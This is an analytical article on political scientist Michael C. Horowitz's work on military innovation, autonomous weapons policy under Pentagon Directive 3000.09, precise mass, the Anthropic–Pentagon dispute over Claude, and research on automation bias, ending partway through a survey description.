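# Michael C. Horowitz on military AI, autonomous weapons and norms for responsible use

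## Horowitz's career and his theory of who gains from new weapons

Michael C. Horowitz is an American political scientist who studies how armed forces take up new technology and how their choices change the balance of power between states. Much of his work concerns military artificial intelligence (AI), including weapons that can select and attack targets once someone activates them, software that recommends targets to commanders, and the rules governments might accept for both. He ran the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. He favours shared norms for military AI over the ban on autonomous weapons that many campaigners want.

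Horowitz earned his doctorate at Harvard and then joined the University of Pennsylvania. He was an assistant professor there when he published *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which established his reputation among security scholars. In April 2022 he went to the Pentagon as director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He was still in that post when the Defense Department reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in January 2023. He later became deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. He left government in 2024, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026). He is now Richard Perry Professor at Penn, director of Perry World House, the university's centre for global affairs, and senior fellow for technology and innovation at the Council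 on Foreign Relations.

### Adoption capacity

In his 2010 book, Horowitz tries to explain why states with access to the same military technology often get very different results from it. His explanation, adoption capacity theory, concerns what he calls major military innovations, meaning large changes in the conduct of war that leading militaries cannot ignore. An innovation includes both the hardware and the way militaries use it. It reaches a "demonstration point" when the first user shows the world roughly what it can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other states then have to respond by adopting the innovation, looking for a counter to it, allying themselves with a state that has it, or staying neutral.

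The response depends on two variables. The first, financial intensity, is the money that adoption requires. Horowitz measures it mainly by the cost of each unit of hardware, and he rates an innovation as less demanding if the underlying technology also has civilian uses. The second, organisational capital, is a military's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. Horowitz never defines it exactly, as the *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies points out, but he uses three indicators. He uses internal documents to judge how broadly a force defines its task, budgets to see how much it spends on experiments, and the time since the last regime change or major lost war to measure its age. A young force that defines its task broadly and spends heavily on experiments has the most organisational capital. He judges how much organisational capital an innovation demands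 by how much the first state to use it had.

High demands of either kind slow an innovation's spread and reduce the number of states that attempt it, but the two kinds affect the balance of power differently. States that are already rich benefit from expensive innovations and are threatened by cheap ones. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation give the first successful user a longer lead, and they can handicap an established power whose officers have built careers on the old way of fighting. It follows that when both demands are low, nearly every state adopts the innovation and none keeps an advantage for long. The book's four cases cover different combinations of the two demands.

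| Innovation | Money required | Reorganisation required | Outcome in Horowitz's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most naval powers allied with the United States, sought counters or stopped competing |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | A wider gap between major powers and the rest, with new entrants as costs fell |
| Battlefleets before 1914 | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain, partly because it had no outdated fleet to replace |
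| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

Horowitz's most frequent example is the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it in 1918, but the Royal Navy, then the world's best operator of battleships, first thought of carrier aircraft as spotters for battleship guns. The Japanese and US navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield and made aircraft the fleet's main weapon. Britain had the invention and the money but was not ready to reorganise around the carrier, and Japanese naval aircraft sank British capital ships near Singapore at the start of the Pacific war. After 1945, carriers spread further than the practice of carrier warfare did. Most countries preferred to invest in submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten a carrier, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

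Critics have concentrated on the organisational variable. The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz defines successful carrier adoption so strictly that France's *Charles de Gaulle* does not qualify, and warns of circular reasoning, because an analyst may infer from a state's success that it had the organisational capital. The reviewer also argues that motive may matter more than capacity, since North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, built nuclear weapons because it badly wanted them. Horowitz answers in the book that motive can explain which states try but not which succeed, and he claims only that capacity is a necessary part of the explanation.

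A more technical dispute concerns suicide bombing. Horowitz had analysed 233 terrorist groups and found that younger ones were more likely to adopt the tactic, which he took as evidence that young organisations are more flexible. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, replied that he had counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if the group had dissolved long before. A group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 had formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and may have formed to use such methods. When Gilli and Gilli controlled for how mechanised each group's enemy was, a rough measure of the incentive to use suicide attacks, the effect of organisational flexibility lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz defended the comparison between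 groups founded before and after 1981, when the tactic first appeared, and objected that armoured vehicles have little to do with the static targets most bombers attack. That objection is a good one, but it does not fix the problem with the founding dates, and the statistical evidence for the theory looks weaker than the naval history. Gilli and Gilli accept that organisational obstacles slow the spread of other innovations, including drones.

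### AI as an enabling technology

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argues that AI is an enabling technology with uses across many other technologies, which makes it more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a submarine. Militaries can use it to direct vehicles without a human operator, to interpret information (the Pentagon's Project Maven began as an attempt to automate the analysis of drone video) and to combine large sets of data for commanders. In Horowitz's view, AI was not yet a major military innovation in 2018, because no force had reorganised its way of fighting around it. He therefore could not use the theory to assign AI a single financial cost or a single organisational demand, and he worked through two scenarios instead.

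In one scenario, commercial companies continue to drive progress and military algorithms stay close to civilian ones. Software that tags holiday photographs, for example, performs much the same task as software that tags vehicles in drone footage. AI then spreads quickly, first movers gain little, and the gap between the United States and China narrows, as do the gaps between other states. In the other scenario, the most valuable military uses have no civilian counterpart, or computing costs exclude all but the richest buyers. The United States and China would then gain a larger lead over everyone else, and either would lose more by failing to adapt. In both scenarios, the United States runs a similar risk of repeating the Royal Navy's experience by inventing the technology while a rival learns to use it.

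Horowitz has since emphasized that danger most. In a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider on the ChinaTalk podcast, he worried that US companies would lead in AI breakthroughs while old bureaucracy and budgeting made the US government lag in using them. He also worried that China might reach the same technology later but adopt it faster.

He made the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all mental tasks. Some company leaders expect the first country to build AGI to gain a decisive military lead. Horowitz told Schneider that this view rests on two doubtful assumptions, that AGI will arrive at a single identifiable moment and that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption. In a late 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he said he expected "a marathon rather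 than a sprint", in which commercial incentives would keep several companies in contention, so a state that fell behind could catch up.

The argument also applies to the fear that China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI first. Horowitz argued that such an attack would make sense only if AGI were a finish line, coming second were worthless, and the attacker knew what to hit and when. Even slight doubt on these points would favour waiting, especially against an opponent able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He still thought AI could change warfare more than cheap drones have, and accepted that very advanced systems might produce better batteries, stealthier materials or new ways to find submarines, though nobody can know when.

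The historical case against a sudden and permanent lockout is persuasive. Schneider supported it with the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which followed American models within months. But electricity did not design better power stations, and if a leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, the record of earlier general technologies is a poor guide to how long a follower has to catch up.

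### Precise mass

In a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Battles of Precise Mass", Horowitz argued that warfare had already changed through "precise mass", the use of large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. For decades the United States had traded quantity for accuracy. Destroying one factory had once taken dozens of bombs, but a single missile could now enter a chosen window, and the arsenal became smaller and more expensive. Precision guidance is now about fifty years old, and commercial manufacturing and advances in autonomy have made basic versions affordable for almost any state and for some militant groups. In the terms of the 2010 theory, the financial barrier to precision strike has fallen sharply, which should hurt the leading power.

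In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) give figures from the 2026 war in which the United States and Israel fought Iran. They put the price of an Iranian Shahed-136, a long-range drone that destroys itself on impact, at $20,000 to $50,000. They compare a $35,000 drone with a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, the price of about 114 drones. Defenders in Ukraine can often shoot down up to 80 percent of a drone barrage, and at that rate about 23 of the 114 would still get through. A cheaper interceptor, the Coyote, costs $125,000 a shot, less than four times the price of the drone.

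Comparing prices alone overstates the attacker's advantage, because a $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a more valuable radar. The supply of interceptors limits defenders more than the price does. On 2 March, shortly after the war began, the United Arab Emirates reported that Iran had already aimed 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles at it. Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025.

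Horowitz recommends that the United States keep small numbers of expensive weapons, such as submarines and bombers, alongside large numbers of cheap systems that a commander can risk losing. He calls this a "high-low mix". In *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, Horowitz (2026) applies the idea to the US Navy, which had 291 ships in May 2026 and had told Congress it needed 381. Large shipyards are full for years ahead, so he proposes autonomous warships small enough for yacht yards to build. The test vessel *Defiant* cost about $25 million without weapons or mission systems. An earlier, larger design was priced at $500 million for the first boat, and Horowitz attributes much of the difference to the beds, kitchens and air conditioning needed for an optional crew. He concedes that the Navy has yet to show that such ships will work reliably under jamming and cyberattack,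 but he considers its organisational preference for large ships the main obstacle.

### Replicator and the obstacles to adoption

The Pentagon's best-known attempt at precise mass, the Replicator Initiative, began while Horowitz worked there. The department announced it in 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in the Indo-Pacific by August 2025. Early purchases included the Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone, and uncrewed boats. By Horowitz's account, several offices worked together to launch the programme, and he argued for ten times its funding. After the deadline, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Replicator had had some successes and acknowledged criticism of its technology and budget, but he did not say how many systems had been delivered.

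His later writing suggests the results were modest. In the Navy article, Horowitz calls LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed, the US military's "first precise mass system". US forces in the Middle East received LUCAS only in December 2025, four months after Replicator's deadline. In March 2026, Horowitz and Kahn put spending on fielding precise mass at less than 0.5 percent of the US defence budget.

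Money may not remain the problem, because the Trump administration asked for around $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027. Horowitz noted the request in *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He also described an exercise in Germany that spring in which Ukrainian drone operators outperformed their American counterparts in a force of roughly 3,500 US soldiers. The Army then decided to phase out a specialised drone unit less than a year old. Horowitz cautioned against reading too much into that decision, which may have reflected a new chief's wish to make a mark. His larger point was that buying drones is not enough, because units also have to learn to use them.

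*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), an August study for the Carnegie Endowment, allows a broader test of Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, which it cites as a foundation. Steckler draws on interviews and personal experience as an Army aviation officer, and sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial weakness, testing requirements, the difficulty of integrating systems, and oversight. Horowitz would expect several of these. As an example of institutional slowness, Steckler cites the Army's new fitness test, which took twelve years to settle.

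Maven is an example of extensive adoption without reorganisation. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, raised it to 5,000. The use of a commercial model fits the first of Horowitz's 2018 scenarios. Yet Steckler finds that the faster targeting brought no strategic success in Iran and did not change the way America fights. By Horowitz's definition, Maven is therefore a technology in use but not yet a military innovation.

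Other findings fit the theory less well. Small drones cannot carry the computing power that the best software needs, and the leading object-recognition models perform roughly 30 percent worse on portable hardware than in the laboratory. Mass production would require substitutes for Chinese components, and these do not yet exist. A military with ample money and a flexible organisation could still face both problems, so unit cost and organisational capital do not fully explain the pace of adoption. Steckler concludes that a total war with a rival such as China would lower most of the barriers, though not all. This supports the critics who stress motive, since the same institutions would move much faster under a greater threat. Steckler does not treat every delay as a failure, because weak testing could endanger soldiers and destroy their trust in the systems, which would slow adoption further.

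### Whether drones have transformed war

Some scholars doubt that a transformation is under way. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, found that drones had changed the battlefield in Ukraine gradually. People still piloted most of them, few worked in broad networks, and their small size kept their effects local. Neither side had gained a decisive edge, partly because each kept adapting to the other. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns that the sheer number of drones encourages strategists to overrate the present and neglect the human element, which has mattered throughout the history of war. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts affordable precise mass among several trends in Ukraine that together amount to a revolution in military affairs.

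Horowitz prefers to ask what is changing and how, rather than whether the change is "revolutionary". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the 1990s debate over a "revolution in military affairs" got stuck on defining that word. He also says that some things haven't changed, and that the F-35 fighter will stay in service for now. This narrows his disagreement with CNAS considerably. The 2024 finding on human pilots has held up fairly well, since Steckler reports that every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot. The claim about local effects fits small quadcopters better than the Shahed, which can fly up to 2,000 kilometres and which Iran used in barrages that destroyed US radar systems.

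Horowitz's theory can partly explain the lack of a decisive edge in Ukraine. It predicts that cheap innovations based on commercial technology will spread quickly and give nobody a long lead. In 2018 he made a related point about the machine gun, which helped the attacker when only one side had it but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War once both did. An analysis from the Hoover Institution adds that low cost is an advantage only if a force can also deliver, replace and adapt its weapons quickly. Horowitz believes that Ukraine does this better than Russia, with repair networks and software updates every six weeks, but this had not brought victory after four and a half years of war.

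## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what human judgment requires

Jamming can cut a cheap drone off from its pilot, which gives militaries a strong reason to let weapons finish an attack on their own. In the United States, the scrutiny such a weapon receives depends on how the Pentagon classifies it under the definitions in its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or specific group of targets to attack. The category includes operator-supervised systems, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still track and rank potential targets, time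 the shot and steer itself, as long as a person chooses what to attack.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. A missile sent after four tanks that a pilot has seen is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to hunt for any tank of the same model in a valley is autonomous.

Noah Tan tests this boundary in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). He suggests that the Pentagon has not settled whether a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" would qualify, though the directive's glossary excludes general classes. In a harder example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The group that an operator selected no longer exists. If the drones then search the area for single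 tanks, it is doubtful that anyone has chosen the ones they hit.

The word "intended" matters too. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. Tan concludes that the military runs a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The same drone could count as autonomous if the military changed its orders.

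### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Horowitz has argued for more than a decade that classifying a weapon as simply autonomous or not leaves out most of what matters. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. They argue that people use the word for three independent things: how far a person supervises the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. A landmine and a toaster are both simple devices that run unsupervised once someone sets them, but they do very different jobs. Calling a machine autonomous is therefore meaningless without naming the task. In a statement that April, CNAS (2015) identified the relevant task for weapons as deciding to attack specific targets.

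Gubrud (2015) objected that agreement on definitions was not the main problem. The objection has some merit, because governments that want no rules can argue about definitions indefinitely. After a decade of UN talks, negotiators have agreed only on how to characterise these weapons and still have no definition.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn returned to the subject in October 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They treat autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on the technology and on how people choose to use it. They think lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They point out that autonomy in weapons is old and often has little to do with modern AI. The Patriot missile system and the Navy's automatic ship guns, both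 in service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person.

Horowitz now uses the term more broadly than he once did. In 2015, he and Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today", and that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. They counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems, but did not class these systems as autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider's 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz said that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. The newer usage fits the directive, whose definition includes supervised systems. But it also makes opposition to autonomous weapons look like opposition to ship defences that few people mind, so it does not answer critics who mainly object to machines that hunt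 people. Even if autonomy is a spectrum, a law or review procedure still needs a threshold.

Horowitz and Kahn divide military operations into three stages, in which leaders decide to start an operation, commanders choose targets, and operators use particular weapons against those targets. AI decision support systems such as Maven belong to the targeting stage. They recommend targets to people, who decide whether to pass them on. The weapon then used may have a lot of autonomy or none.

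The division makes it easier to see which rule applies to which system, but it leaves a gap. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that the working text in the UN talks does not cover decision support systems. Some participants argue that such software raises similar concerns, and cite Israel's reported use of it in Gaza. If software proposes a target, a hurried officer accepts it and a semi-autonomous weapon strikes it, the operation satisfies every definition even though a human gave it very little thought. Horowitz accepts that this stage is dangerous, and told Schneider he worries about it more than about drone swarms.

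### How Directive 3000.09 works

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests and a legal review. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon at each of two points.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
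| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
| Control | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks for input; the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off |
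| Failure | The design minimises failures, and test plans exist | Tests reflect realistic conditions, engineers can reprogram the system quickly, and monitoring is in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI at both reviews. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, environment or targets requires a new review. The directive does not restrict research and prototyping, which come before the first review.

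Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two exemptions for supervised systems apply only if the targets are objects such as missiles or drones, so a weapon that selects people by itself always needs senior approval. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

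Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", and the reviews and the human-judgment standard date from 2012. The new version added a working group to advise the reviewers, the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and duties for its new AI office. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the department had to review the policy after ten years, and that the war in Ukraine had shown the value of weapons that can work through jamming. He also wanted to correct misunderstandings. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many officials believed autonomous weapons were forbidden. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Horowitz describes its criteria as a checklist of things any weapon should already be able to do.

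Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the directive too weak and its reviews too secret. Horowitz's description of the directive as a list of existing requirements gives some support to the first criticism, since such a list adds no new limits. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, although a separate legal review is still required. The reviewers are all Pentagon officials, and the directive does not require the department to publish their decisions or disclose that a review took place. Tan found no report that the United States had authorised an offensive autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it had not.

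Horowitz replies that extra reviews make senior leaders look harder at unfamiliar weapons and give troops more confidence in them. The process may well do both, but outsiders cannot check, and confidence among troops is not the same as accountability to the public.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate essays on the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz found more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He thought updating the directive made sense because the technology is changing so quickly, and that a new version could also be easier for the public to understand.

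### Human judgment in five cases

The directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations, which explained that the right level varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. Horowitz reads the phrase as requiring an informed human decision before the use of force. He stresses that this is different from a "human in the loop", a phrase his office deliberately kept out of the directive because it suggests continuous supervision of each weapon. (Nuclear weapons are an exception, because US policy does require a human in the loop for decisions to use them.)

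The US government rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" for a similar reason. Horowitz argues that it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided missiles, let alone unguided bombs, do not meet. Advocates want a legal minimum of human involvement, usually including limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate. The directive already requires developers to respect a commander's intended time and area. Much of the practical disagreement is about whether such limits should be binding law or a policy the Pentagon can waive and rewrite.

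Horowitz's examples show how much the standard can cover. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it, but can switch on an automatic mode if more missiles arrive than a person could track. A commander has authorised the ship's defence, and an operator has decided when to switch the mode on. The gun then selects targets by itself, but they are objects close to the ship, and the mode is used against an immediate threat. Supervision is the weak point, because an operator who cannot track all the missiles cannot check each shot.

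His next case is an imagined air-to-air missile with AI targeting. A commander authorises the use of force, a pilot launches the missile, and the missile then turns on its seeker and finds a target with computer vision. Nobody can call it back. Horowitz says this is already true of radar-guided missiles, and he acknowledged to Schneider that the radar such a missile destroys might be on top of a school. The comparison is convincing as long as the pilot knows roughly what is in front of the missile. The pilot knows less about what the missile will meet as its range or search time increases, and the directive sets no numerical limit on either.

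The standard is even harder to apply to an autonomous combat aircraft. The Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly beside a human pilot, who would still oversee the use of force. Horowitz imagines a later version that a commander sends into a war zone to find and attack enemy bombers. The commander chooses the mission and the class of target, and the aircraft makes every later choice. Horowitz considers the commander's order an exercise of human judgment and holds the commander accountable for the result. But the situation may change after take-off, and the commander cannot respond without a working radio link. The weapon has to detect that it has left the conditions it was approved for, and its ability to do so is hard to test in advance.

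Horowitz considers a ground tank the hardest to build and test because it would face so many kinds of targets and situations. He expects it to need close oversight and a narrow mission unless AI improves substantially. As a rule of thumb, he finds autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. Software may identify ships and aircraft very accurately, but deciding whether a particular person is a combatant is much harder. This advice is sensible, but it comes from his own reading of the technology. The requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment would not stop a more optimistic official from approving the tank.

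The Ukrainian drones he described to Schneider already exist. A pilot flies the drone towards its target, and if jamming breaks the link in the last kilometre, the drone completes the attack. If the pilot has already chosen a particular vehicle, the weapon is semi-autonomous and the human decision is clear. Some of these drones may also carry a library of permitted targets. If the drone uses the library to choose a vehicle after losing contact, it becomes autonomous mid-flight, possibly without the pilot knowing which vehicle it will strike.

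*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a reported attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said that AI identified the targets within a selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A person chose the place and the time. Whether that person made an informed decision about the use of force depends on what they knew about everyone in the area, and the phrase "appropriate levels" does not specify how much a commander needs to know.

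### Effectiveness, accountability and dignity

In a 2016 essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Horowitz divided the ethical debate into three questions: whether autonomous weapons can work effectively, whether people can remain accountable for them, and whether letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity.

Horowitz is most confident about effectiveness. He told Schneider that a weapon is ready when it performs at least as well as existing ones, and that militaries have a strong incentive to insist on this because unreliable weapons endanger their own side. If a machine hits the intended target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old, he considers it the better weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes that respond to countless features of their surroundings, and wants new rules for them. Older systems such as the Phalanx mostly follow fixed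 rules, so their good record is weak evidence about weapons that use machine learning. The incentive Horowitz describes is real, but it is strongest for failures that hurt a military's own troops or waste its weapons. An army under pressure might accept more mistakes that harm civilians.

Horowitz argues that the law already requires a responsible person for every use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm proportionate to the military gain. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that these laws govern human decisions, and wants rules that reach beyond individual intent. If a commander uses an approved weapon as trained and it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the commander is responsible on Horowitz's account, but a court may find that the commander did nothing wrong. The same problem arises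 when an ordinary missile malfunctions. It is more serious if misidentification is a regular risk of the software, because responsibility then lies partly with the people who built, tested and approved it. The directive's reviews could help investigators trace that responsibility, but only if they can see the records.

Schneider raised a more basic difficulty by asking what good legal duties are if a defense secretary orders commanders to kill everyone on a boat. Horowitz answered that this would be a problem with the Pentagon's compliance with the law and a reason not to do business with it at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons. In his June essay, he conceded that human accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks, and he questioned whether anyone trusts the current White House to do so. This concession is very important because his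 case relies on accountability where his critics want fixed limits.

Supporters of the dignity objection hold that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill a person, so delegating the decision is wrong even if the machine never misses. Horowitz told Schneider that he does not find the ethical arguments very persuasive if a human remains responsible and the weapon works better. But better accuracy cannot answer the dignity objection. A stronger reply is that an artillery shell also kills people whom nobody has looked at, so supporters of the objection need to explain why software is worse. This is easiest for weapons that pick out individual people and hardest for weapons that attack missiles or empty vehicles.

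### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, a disagreement over these terms became a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract limited the government's use of Claude in two ways. By Vinh Nguyen's account in the essays with Horowitz, the limits barred lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded to be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". After Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies, and the two sides went to court.

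Anthropic's phrase was "fully autonomous weapons", which is not a category in the directive. If it means every weapon in the Pentagon's autonomous category, it covers the Phalanx in automatic mode. It could also mean only weapons that no one can stop after launch, which would exclude supervised defences but might include some ordinary homing missiles. On the narrowest reading, it means weapons that decide by themselves whom to kill and when, which probably no military has. A company and a government could therefore sign the same clause and disagree about nearly every system it affects. Horowitz and Kahn believe this difference in interpretation contributed to the rupture.

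Horowitz told Schneider that he had no problem with Anthropic's underlying position. He agreed that large language models are not ready to power autonomous weapons, and doubted that one could pass the Pentagon's reviews, partly because nobody has worked out how to test such models for this purpose. He considered the worry about mass surveillance legitimate, though he feared it more from other agencies. But he complained that Anthropic's vague phrase had spread and confused everyone else. He also called the dispute needless because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to put language models into autonomous weapons, and Anthropic accepted that such weapons could make sense.

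Horowitz was fairly sympathetic to a distinction between the cloud and the "edge", meaning computers on the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon usually has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in a data centre cannot control it. A company could therefore sell cloud access for planning and logistics and stay out of autonomous weapons. But a cloud model can still be used in targeting, and Claude was already helping Maven process targets. A company that objects to any AI role in choosing whom to attack would need a different limit.

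There was more reason for the dispute than Horowitz suggests. If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, the restriction would have had little immediate effect, yet the Pentagon still refused it. Nguyen says the unresolved question is who may set the limits: the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. The June memorandum supports the executive branch's claim. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Horowitz questioned how the United States would benefit from losing the technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

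### Proposals in Congress

Congress has begun to write its own rules through the annual defence policy bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

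In October, Horowitz and Kahn complained that the Senate's draft contained dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation", and they attributed such measures partly to confusion about AI and weapons. But in June, Horowitz had urged Congress to keep paying close attention to military AI because he doubted that the administration would restrain itself. Nguyen went further and proposed writing the revised directive into law once the Pentagon issues it.

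Statutes are slow to change, and one with a careless definition could restrict ship defences that have worked for decades. But a deputy secretary could not simply waive a statute, and a new administration could not rewrite it alone. A short law could require a human decision before any use of lethal force, specify what the person must know about the target and the area, and leave the testing procedures to the Pentagon. That would meet much of Horowitz's objection to detail and give his critics part of the legal minimum they want.

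## When people trust military AI too much or too little

Rules that keep a human in charge of force assume that the person will use the machine's output sensibly. Horowitz studies two ways this can go wrong. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the advice is good. Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review that someone who treats an algorithm as 95 percent accurate when it is right 80 percent of the time is showing automation bias. By the same logic, treating that algorithm as a coin flip would be algorithm aversion.

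Trusting military AI too much or too little can cause deaths. In 2003, two accidents with the US Patriot missile system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe went wrong, and crews were used to defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of the opposite error. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

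In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust an AI system too much to suspect an error. Automation bias is hard to measure because whether trust is excessive depends on how reliable the system is and what its user knows about it.

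### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China they sampled only urban adults. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see all the features clearly.

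After the first answer, a supposed team member usually offered advice, and the respondent could change the answer or keep it. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. These three variations produce eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, respondents received no advice and could not change their answer.

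Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured switching, or how often people changed their answer after receiving advice. They compared it with an index of each person's AI background, which combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it or of programming, and factual knowledge. Knowledge had the smallest weight because the two quiz questions were so hard that only 25 people got both completely right. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest level of background, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the highest level.

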